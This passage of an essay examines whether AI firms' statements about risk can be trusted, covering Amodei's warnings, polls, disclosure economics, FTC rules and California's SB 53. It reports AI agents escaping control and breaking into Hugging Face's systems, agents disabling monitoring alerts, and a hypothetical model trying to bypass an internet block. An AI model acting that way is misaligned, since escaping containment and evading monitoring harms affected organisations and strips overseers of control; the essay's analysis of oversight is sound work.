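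The last of these is the best kind of evidence, because it compares what a speaker says with what he is willing to give up. But Altman does better than Amodei by that standard. According to Kommersant's *Politico*, Altman had said that OpenAI wouldn't sell shares to the public in 2026 because of safety concerns. Karpf nonetheless believes that Amodei means what he writes, and says one can't say the same of Altman, so reputation evidently matters a lot too.

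These points show that Amodei might have given his warning even if the danger were small, which makes it weaker evidence but not worthless. They don't show that anything he asserted was false. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 0.3 chance that the danger is serious. If she thinks Amodei would certainly have kept quiet about a small danger, his warning should convince her. If she thinks he was twice as likely to warn of a serious danger as of a small one, her estimate should rise to about 0.46 (0.3 × 2 ÷ (0.3 × 2 + 0.7)). It should stay at 0.3 only if she thinks he was equally likely to write the essay either way. Calling the essay marketing justifies ignoring it only in that last case, and few critics claimed that much.

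In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) thinks the cynical readings are plainly false. He cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, in which over half gave at least a 10 per cent chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. He adds that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that warning people would be a very stupid way to seek commercial gain. The investor's complaint in August supports this last point, since he thought Amodei's warnings had fed a backlash against the data centres that AI companies need.

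Alexander's evidence is strong on whether AI is dangerous in general. It is less relevant to the newer parts of the warning, because academics surveyed in 2024 couldn't have known how fast AI was improving inside Anthropic in the summer of 2026. It also doesn't address the objection of critics who accept the danger but oppose the remedy, since a person can be sincerely worried and still favour rules that happen to help his own company.

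Karpf comes close to this position. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and he believes Amodei's concern is real. But he thinks each of the proposals benefits Anthropic and that the company will revise them whenever they get in its way. So he accepts most of what Amodei asserts but rejects the implication that a worried insider's plan must serve the public good. Webber would expect a careful listener to respond this way. Yet Karpf doubts that most people can, writing that nobody can read the essay neutrally. People who already think Amodei is the good AI boss will see responsible leadership in it, and people who think he is a huckster "will read it as more hucksterdom." If that is true of most readers, they learned very little from the essay, because they finished it with the view they already had.

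Some readers also lost information for reasons unrelated to suspicion. In the July attack, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems without either company initially knowing. Amodei called this "the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident", and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* wrongly described it as involving "a joint project between OpenAI and Hugging Face". Anyone who relied on that article would have thought the warning's main example much less alarming than it was.

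### Did the public discount the warnings?

Americans heard the warnings and mostly didn't dismiss them. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports on a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, which ended eight days after Amodei's essay appeared. In that poll, 69 per cent said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, 55 per cent thought slowing down would be good, and 13 per cent thought it would be bad. But 73 per cent worried that the companies hadn't gone far enough to prevent serious harm. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports on a Politico poll of 2,064 adults from 13 to 15 September, in which 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity and 48 per cent wanted a pause.

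Quinnipiac's poll shows most clearly that people can distrust the companies and still fear their technology. It found that 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 73 per cent were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. At least 47 per cent (74 + 73 − 100) must therefore distrust those leaders while sharing a concern the leaders have been raising.

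Their distrust may even have made them more worried, since a dangerous technology is more frightening when it's controlled by people you don't trust. But the poll can't show that the firms' warnings persuaded anyone, because people had also heard about the attack on Hugging Face, and some had read warnings from scientists who don't work for AI companies.

The people with the power to act on the warnings were harder to persuade. President Trump called the fear that AI could take over the world a "hoax". According to Alberto, Trump also refused the slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and China's Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Both governments had strategic reasons to reject a slowdown, so it is hard to tell how much suspicion of Anthropic mattered, and that suspicion may only have given them a convenient objection.

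People who doubted Amodei's September essay weren't completely sceptical. In a November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that a White House accord with AI companies had since recommended steps similar to embedding evaluators, and that Anthropic itself had begun working with such evaluators. Those who doubted the first essay can compare this one commitment with what Anthropic did.

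### Vigilance and well-placed trust

Many philosophers and psychologists would say that listeners should always be checking speakers. Sperber, Clément and colleagues argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010) that human communication could not have lasted without such checking. If listeners believed everything, speakers would exploit them until listening no longer benefited them. People therefore habitually guard against misinformation by considering whether the source is competent and well-meaning, and whether the content fits what they already know.

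Sperber and his colleagues see vigilance as compatible with trust, and compare it to walking down a crowded street. Pedestrians trust one another not to collide, but they still watch where others are going and pay closer attention when somebody moves oddly. Most of the time this takes almost no effort. On this view, a vigilant reader of a safety report can begin by believing it and look harder when something seems wrong.

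Both kinds of check are difficult with AI firms. Outsiders know little about unreleased models, so they can't easily compare a firm's claims with anything. They can only examine the source. This may explain why reactions to Amodei's essay dwelt so much on his share offering and his friends, which anyone can look up. His claim that AI had been speeding up inside the companies since the summer was more important and received less scrutiny.

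In *A Question of Trust* (2002), her Reith Lectures for the BBC, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that societies shouldn't simply aim for more trust. She said people should trust those who deserve it and refuse to trust those who don't. Whether Quinnipiac's 74 per cent is good or bad news therefore depends on whether the leaders of AI companies deserve trust. If they don't, the figure is too low. If one firm is honest and another habitually misleads, a public that distrusts both equally is wrong about the honest one, and raising trust in both would only make the public wrong about the other instead.

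O'Neill also doubted that polls reveal how people actually place their trust, because people keep relying on institutions they say they distrust. Pew's figures partly illustrate her point. Only a third of American adults had at least some confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, yet almost half used chatbots, and a fifth asked them for medical advice. Some of those asking for medical advice were presumably in the trusting third, but for all of them to be, well over half of that third would have to be taking medical questions to a chatbot.

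She also argued that societies wanting to restore trust should worry less about secrecy and more about deception. This matters for a firm that publishes a great deal, because a long and accurate safety report can still deceive readers by leaving out one danger.

O'Neill's standard supports suspicion only if that suspicion distinguishes between speakers and between claims. Karpf's does, because he distinguishes Amodei from Altman, and the danger Amodei describes from the plan Amodei proposes. A respondent who trusts no AI company leader may be just as reasonable, but her answer gives an honest firm no reason to stay honest.

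### How suspicion can force firms to speak

Economists have a more precise argument that suspicion can be useful. In 1981, Sanford Grossman (*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*) and Paul Milgrom (*Good News and Bad News*) separately showed that sellers may reveal what they know even when no law requires it, if buyers are suspicious enough of silence.

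Suppose an AI firm's risk level is a whole number from 1 (safest) to 5, with each level equally likely. The firm knows its level and can either prove it to the public or stay quiet, but it can't lie. It wants the public to think its level is as low as possible.

1. If readers take silence to mean the average level, 3, then firms at levels 1 and 2 look better by proving their level, so they do.
2. Readers notice that only firms at levels 3, 4 and 5 are still quiet. Silence now suggests an average of 4, so firms at level 3 prove their level too.
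3. Only levels 4 and 5 remain, and silence suggests 4.5. Firms at level 4 speak up.
4. Only firms at level 5 stay quiet, and everybody knows what their silence means.

Economists call this process unravelling. The firm in the example behaves much like one that practises lawyerly truthfulness. In Milgrom's version, a seller can also make claims that are true but vague, and the buyer's best response is to assume the worst case consistent with the claim. A firm at level 4 could prove that its level is "no higher than 4". A trusting reader might guess the middle of the range, 2.5, but a sceptical one would conclude that the level is 4, since a firm at 3 would have said "no higher than 3". This is defensive reading, and if everybody read this way, firms would gain nothing by being vague.

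Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested in a laboratory whether people read silence this way. One player, the sender, saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to the other player, the receiver, or withhold it, but couldn't lie about it. Senders earned more the higher the receiver guessed, while receivers earned more for guessing accurately. High numbers were therefore good news, the reverse of the risk levels above. If players had reasoned as the theory predicts, senders would have shown every number except perhaps the lowest.

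Senders showed the good numbers and withheld many of the bad ones. This was a sensible strategy, because many receivers weren't suspicious enough and guessed too high when a number was withheld. Senders' beliefs about what receivers would guess were accurate on average. Receivers did better when they repeatedly learned the true numbers after guessing.

Brown, Camerer and Lovallo found similar evidence in *To Review or Not to Review?* (2012), a study of 1,303 widely released films, some of which distributors had kept from critics until they opened. The withheld films took 10 to 30 per cent more at the box office than comparable films, even though filmgoers should have taken the missing reviews as a sign of a bad film.

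In the risk example, readers who stop at the first step keep taking silence to mean a risk level of 3. Firms at levels 4 and 5 then stay quiet and pass for average. Because these readers are not suspicious enough, they underestimate the danger from the silent firms by about 1.5 levels.

### Which conditions does AI risk meet?

The argument works only if firms can prove their claims, and AI firms can prove only some of theirs. An independent organisation can confirm a benchmark score, as ARC Prize did for Astra. But the public can't tell a true claim about private testing from a false one, so the safest firms can't set themselves apart unless they let outsiders observe the testing. Amodei recognises this problem and calls embedded evaluators the key step for the "verifiability" of any promise to slow down.

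The unravelling also requires readers to know that the firm has the information, and with AI they often don't. A firm can say that it hasn't finished its tests, and sometimes that is true. Suppose half of all firms have no proof of their level, and readers can't tell which ones. Firms at levels 1 to 3 disclose if they can. The silent firms are then the half without proof, whose average level is 3, and the firms at levels 4 and 5 that are hiding what they know, which make up another fifth of all firms. The average level of the silent firms is (0.5 × 3 + 0.2 × 4.5) ÷ 0.7, or about 3.4. A firm at level 4 looks safer if it stays silent than if it proves its level, so the unravelling stops there, even though every reader reasons perfectly.

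This also gives firms a reason not to run a test, because a firm that hasn't looked for a danger has an honest excuse for saying nothing about it. Firms can have other respectable reasons for silence, since publishing exactly how a model breaks into computers could help criminals, and publishing how a firm trains its models could help competitors.

To correct for what a firm says about risk, readers also have to know what the firm wants them to believe. In most markets this is obvious. Everybody knows that a heater company wants its heaters to seem safe, but people disagree about what AI firms want. Trent thinks Anthropic profits from making its technology seem dangerous, while the investor who complained in August thought the same warnings were bad for the whole industry. If a firm might want to seem either safe or frighteningly powerful, readers can't tell which way to correct for its silence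 or its warnings. Some of the disagreement over Amodei's essay comes from this uncertainty about what he stood to gain.

The argument depends on listeners being suspicious enough to notice a particular omission and infer something from it, whereas the polls measured how people feel about companies in general. Someone who tells Quinnipiac that she has no trust at all in AI leaders may still read a safety report without noticing that it omits cyberattacks. People can improve with repeated feedback, as the receivers in the laboratory did, but they rarely learn an AI model's true risk level afterwards. An incident such as the attack on Hugging Face is one of the few occasions when they learn anything close to it.

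Suspicion can also be too broad to work. Unravelling never starts if readers discount a firm's proof of its level. Suppose readers respond to any disclosed level by guessing halfway between it and the worst, 5. They then treat a firm that proves it is at level 1 as a 3, and one that proves it is at level 2 as a 3.5. If they take silence to mean 3, no firm gains by disclosing, so all stay silent. The result is the same as if nobody had been suspicious of silence, and the safest firm cannot show that it is safe.

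## Can laws and outside checks make firms' statements about risk reliable?

Readers can't force a firm to prove what it tells them about risk, but a government can punish the firm for misleading them, and an outside evaluator can examine the evidence on their behalf. Firms can also reduce suspicion by stating outright what they now leave readers to infer.

### The overall impression

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive business practices in the United States. Under the test it described in a letter to Congress (FTC, 1983), a company deceives if it says, omits or does something that is "likely to mislead the consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances" and that is material, meaning that it would probably affect what people buy or how they use it. The FTC doesn't have to show that the company actually deceived anyone.

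This test covers what an advertisement implies as well as what it states. The FTC judges "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". Accurate text may not make up for a false headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. Fine print often doesn't correct a misleading claim for the same reason. If reasonable people could take a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one. So the heater company couldn't defend "In all our laboratory tests, not one heater has caught fire" by pointing out that it was true.

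The test comes close to Leth's view that speakers should answer for whatever listeners have good reason to infer, although the FTC doesn't call a statement that fails the test a lie. The test doesn't require intent, so it also covers companies that mislead by accident. Intent still counts as evidence, since the FTC presumes that a reading is reasonable if the company meant to convey it.

Companies get some protection when careless or eccentric readers misunderstand them. A few people may believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but a baker who sells it in America hasn't deceived them. The FTC also generally ignores obvious exaggeration and honest opinions whose source and limits consumers understand. But putting "we believe" in front of a claim doesn't protect an AI firm if it doesn't hold the belief or if readers would reasonably take the claim as a statement of fact.

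This test is weak for AI risk because it protects people who are choosing products. A hospital may suffer a cyberattack by a model that it never bought and the firm never sold. The firm's statement about that model may matter a great deal to the hospital without affecting any purchase, so it's doubtful that the FTC could treat it as material.

### What California prohibits

California filled part of this gap with SB 53, enacted in September 2025. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a firm that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a firm breaks the law if it says anything "materially false or misleading" about the catastrophic risks its models pose or about how it manages them. Firms with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and make no materially false or misleading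 statement about whether they do. The law excuses a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The codified version in Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which took effect on 1 January 2026, has the same wording.

SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind listed in the law, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision or a model evading its developer's control. SB 53 therefore doesn't cover a firm's false assurance that its chatbot gives sound medical advice, but the FTC's test might.

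SB 53 doesn't define "misleading", so a court would have to decide whether the word refers to the overall impression on a reasonable reader, as it does for the FTC, or to something narrower. The law's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith also depends partly on the speaker's state of mind, while the FTC looks mainly at what the listener is led to believe. A press officer who sincerely believes what she implies is acting in good faith, but the exception may not protect the firm if nobody asked the engineers, because the statement must also be reasonable.

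One of the private definitions discussed earlier now has legal backing. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to third parties, so a firm whose own staff use a model all day can truthfully say it hasn't deployed it. The largest firms must regularly send a state office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. California's public records law exempts these summaries, so officials learn something about those risks but the public does not.

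### One sentence under both tests

Suppose an AI firm announces, "In 10,000 safety tests, our model never tried to leave its test environment." This is true, but each test lasted half an hour. On jobs lasting several days, the firm's engineers twice caught the model trying to get round a block on internet access. If an executive said the same thing under oath, the rule in *Bronston* would probably protect him from a perjury conviction.

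If the sentence appears on a product page, it probably fails the FTC's test. A reasonable customer would conclude that the model stays where people put it, and the FTC treats claims that significantly involve safety as material. A footnote giving the length of the tests might not be enough. The firm would have a better defence if it had advertised only to security specialists, because the FTC would then consider how a typical specialist would understand the sentence, and specialists might wonder how long the tests lasted. If the firm used the sentence only in a letter to a senator about a model it doesn't sell, the FTC's test would hardly apply.

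SB 53 covers the letter as well as the product page, but only if the sentence is about catastrophic risk. The firm could argue that two failed attempts to reach the internet would not have injured 50 people or cost $1 billion. California could reply that the sentence is a general reassurance that the firm can control its model, and that losing control is one of the dangers on the law's list.

If California won that argument, the firm could still invoke the exception. Its press office may never have heard about the two attempts, but the engineers had seen them and a few questions would have revealed them, so the firm would struggle to show that its statement was reasonable. If the attempts had instead happened a month after the announcement, the statement would have been fair when the firm published it, and SB 53's ban on misleading statements includes no express duty to correct a statement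 that later becomes misleading.

### Accusations so far

Fortune (2026) reported an early accusation under SB 53 in February 2026. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. These safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report that came with the model.

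This shows why it can be hard to hold firms to promises they wrote themselves. If a promise is ambiguous, a firm can claim it complied under whichever reading fits what it did. SB 53 lets firms revise their frameworks as long as they publish each material change with a justification within 30 days. A firm that fears prosecution could therefore make its next framework vaguer, and its later claims to have followed that framework would then carry less legal risk and tell the public less.

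On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by assuring it that experiments with its models took place under strict control and constant oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had already escaped. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single OpenAI out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that the company has published detailed reports on the attack and strengthened its safeguards (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

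IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that Bonta's two claims are for unfair competition and public nuisance, and that no court has ruled on them. Unfair competition includes unlawful business practices, so a breach of SB 53 could become relevant, but both claims rest on older and broader laws. The case may also do little to clarify how courts treat implicature. If OpenAI told the public that oversight was constant when it wasn't, its statement was false, and a court could rule against it without considering what it implied.

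Bonta's statements also need careful reading. He called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which could suggest 80 cyberattacks. IBTimes UK explains that these were more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI reported losing control of agents during testing, not 80 confirmed attacks.

### Hedging and silence

Firms may respond to liability by saying less or by hedging everything. Suppose a lawyer at an AI firm reads a draft warning that a new model might be able to attack power stations. Someone may accuse the firm of exaggerating if the model turns out to be harmless, or of understating the danger with the word "might" if it turns out to be worse. To the lawyer, it looks safer to say nothing, or to list every conceivable risk without saying which ones the engineers worry about.

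SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith should protect an honest warning that proves mistaken. The law also requires a large developer that deploys a new frontier model to publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, so complete silence is illegal in that case. But neither provision helps much with voluntary statements made before a model's release, such as OpenAI's disclosure that it couldn't rule out Critical capability in Astra, because firms can choose not to make them.

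Mandatory disclosure also faces a legal threat. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is challenging a different California law that requires firms to publish summaries of their training data. The company argues that the requirement violates its right to free speech, and legal experts worry that an appeals court ruling could weaken other transparency laws. A ban on misleading statements is probably safer from such challenges than a duty to publish, because American courts have long allowed governments to punish misleading commercial speech. If courts struck down the duty but kept the ban, firms would have even more reason to stay silent.

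A firm can withhold information honestly. SB 53 allows firms to redact their reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. In general, they must describe the kind of information they removed and explain why. Grice's example of a speaker who says that her lips are sealed is much the same, since nobody takes her silence to mean that there's nothing to tell.

### What an evaluator can confirm

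When a law bans misleading statements, officials still have to find out which statements are misleading. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complains that California has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and must depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Whistleblowers may be the most useful of these, because they know what a statement leaves out. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that employees of a large developer can now report it to the authorities if they believe it has made materially false or misleading statements about its framework.

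An earlier draft of California's bill would have required audits from 2030, to give the new industry of AI auditors time to grow, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Legislators dropped the requirement, according to a later California Legislature analysis. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. The accord that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 also calls for an external auditor, internal controls and a board committee, but it is voluntary and has no legal force. That month, Anthropic pledged to give embedded evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and OpenAI pledged to do the same.

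How much an outsider can confirm depends on the claim.

| The firm's claim | What an evaluator can establish |
|---|---|
| "The model scored 63 per cent on this test." | Whether it gets that score again under the same conditions |
| "We have paused large training runs." | Whether records of chip use agree, if they cover all the firm's chips |
| "We followed our safety framework." | Whether the firm took the steps that the framework spells out |
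| "The model never tried to escape during testing." | Whether the surviving records show an attempt |
| "The model is safe." | Which dangers somebody looked for and didn't find |

Even if an evaluator truthfully confirms that a model made no escape attempts in testing, readers can't conclude that it will make none in use. If a model makes no attempt in *n* independent tests, a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit on its true rate of attempts at about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95 per cent confidence. For 10,000 tests, the limit is 0.03 per cent, so if customers give the model a million similar tasks a day, the test results are consistent with up to 300 attempts a day. The calculation also assumes that customers' tasks resemble the tests, but jobs that last several days don't resemble half-hour ones.

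Records can also be incomplete. According to the Associated Press, Bonta notes in his suit that OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. An evaluator who relied on incomplete records could sincerely confirm a false claim.

Auditors can also be lawyerly. "We found no evidence that the firm departed from its framework" can be true even if the auditor only spent two days reading documents the firm selected. Readers will assume the auditor searched properly, just as the journalist assumed the heater tests covered a whole night. SB 53 requires large developers to report how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, but the developers write that summary themselves. Readers would learn more if auditors published what they asked to see, what the firm refused, and how long they spent.

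An embedded evaluator's big advantage over an annual auditor is that she can ask another question the next morning. She can follow up on an answer, as the lawyer who questioned Bronston could, and she can also read the files. A January audit can't cover a model the firm starts training in March, but someone who works in the building may hear about it.

An independent evaluator working inside a firm makes what the firm's statements imply more trustworthy only if she can tell the public what those statements leave out. If she needs the firm's permission to publish, the firm can announce that independent evaluators work there and let people assume that they would speak up if anything were wrong.

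Even official disclosure can leave the public unable to tell which firms have had safety problems. From 2027, California must publish a yearly report on serious AI safety incidents, but the information will be anonymized and combined. If the report lists a total of 12 incidents, readers won't be able to tell from it whether a particular firm had none of them or all 12.

### Saying what readers would otherwise infer

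The firm in the example could have avoided the whole problem by writing a better announcement:

*In 10,000 half-hour tests, our model never tried to leave its test environment. On jobs lasting several days, it tried twice to get round a block on internet access, and our engineers stopped it. By "tried" we mean that it ran a command that would have connected it to the internet if the block had failed. These tests don't show that the model will stay within its limits on long jobs.*

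The announcement now says whether the model stays where people put it, which is what readers care about. It also defines the word most open to dispute, and its last sentence states what readers shouldn't conclude. Grice noted that a speaker can cancel an implicature by adding a clause like this. Each addition replaces a possible inference with an assertion, and the firm would be lying if it believed that assertion was false. Readers who trust only what the firm says outright can therefore use the whole announcement.

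If newspapers then report that the model has never tried to escape, the firm should correct them. The firm didn't cause the mistake, but it benefits from the mistake and can easily see it. A correction in a footnote on its website would reach almost nobody who read the headline, so the firm would have to write to the newspapers and post the correction wherever it announced the result.

AI firms have done some of these things in individual cases. Anthropic published its definition of "leads" along with its figure of 26 per cent, and OpenAI revised several of the metrics it had published for Astra. A standing commitment would be more useful because readers could also learn from a firm's silence. If a firm always corrected misreadings it knew about, a widely reported claim that it left uncorrected would probably be accurate. Large developers could put these commitments in the frameworks that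 SB 53 requires them to publish and follow, and it could then be illegal for them to falsely claim that they had kept the commitments.

These norms have drawbacks. The better announcement is about five times as long as the original, and a firm that adds a warning to every sentence will make the few that matter hard to notice. A firm can also follow the norms to the letter by warning against a conclusion nobody would draw, without addressing the one readers are likely to draw. "These results don't prove that the model is conscious" would be true but would not help a worried hospital. A better rule would require firms to show a draft to a few outsiders, ask what they believe about the danger, and rewrite it if they have the wrong idea.

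### Should companies lose the milder treatment?

A company's lawyers could take Webber's ranking as advice to mislead using only true sentences, since the penalty is smaller than for lying. He puts honesty first, but if people condemn misleading only mildly, a firm that would otherwise have been candid may decide that misleading them is worth it.

Companies also have less claim than individuals to leniency for misleading statements. Adler was lenient because people need privacy and tact, but that need hardly arises when an AI firm describes a danger, and a firm with legitimate secrets can say that it's keeping them. Both the FTC's test and SB 53 already prohibit misleading statements as well as false ones.

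Punishing misleading statements as heavily as lies might remove a firm's reason not to lie. A firm that has decided to deceive could then choose whichever method works better, and reporters might lose the reliable assertions that make questioning it worthwhile. A calculation with invented numbers suggests that this needn't happen. Suppose a firm gains 5 by leaving the public with a false belief, and a regulator can prove 60 per cent of lies but only 30 per cent of misleading statements, because for those it has to show what readers reasonably inferred.

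| Fine for either deception | Value of lying | Value of misleading | Value of candour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 − 0.6 × 10 = −1 | 5 − 0.3 × 10 = 2 | 0 |
| 20 | 5 − 0.6 × 20 = −7 | 5 − 0.3 × 20 = −1 | 0 |

The firm misleads under the lower fine but does best by being candid under the higher one. Even with the higher fine, lying is still its worst choice because lies are easier to prove. A legislature can therefore set the same maximum fine for misleading as for lying without encouraging firms to lie, and the public can continue to think worse of liars.

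California's fines are probably too low to make firms' statements about risk reliable. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) puts the maximum fine under SB 53 at $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue.

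Raising the fine can also discourage honest firms from speaking. If a court mistakes one honest statement in 20 for a misleading one, a fine of 20 costs an honest firm an average of 1 per statement, so a firm that gains less than that from a voluntary statement will keep quiet.

The calculation also changes when nobody outside the firm has seen the model. Suppose a regulator can then prove only 10 per cent of deceptions, whether lies or misleading statements. Lying and misleading would be equally attractive, and the fine would have to exceed 50 to deter either. At that level, each honest statement would cost the firm 2.5. If an evaluator inside the firm raised the regulator's chances of proof to 60 per cent for lies and 30 per cent for misleading statements, a fine of 20 would be enough again. The evaluator's records could also help an honest firm show that its statements were fair.
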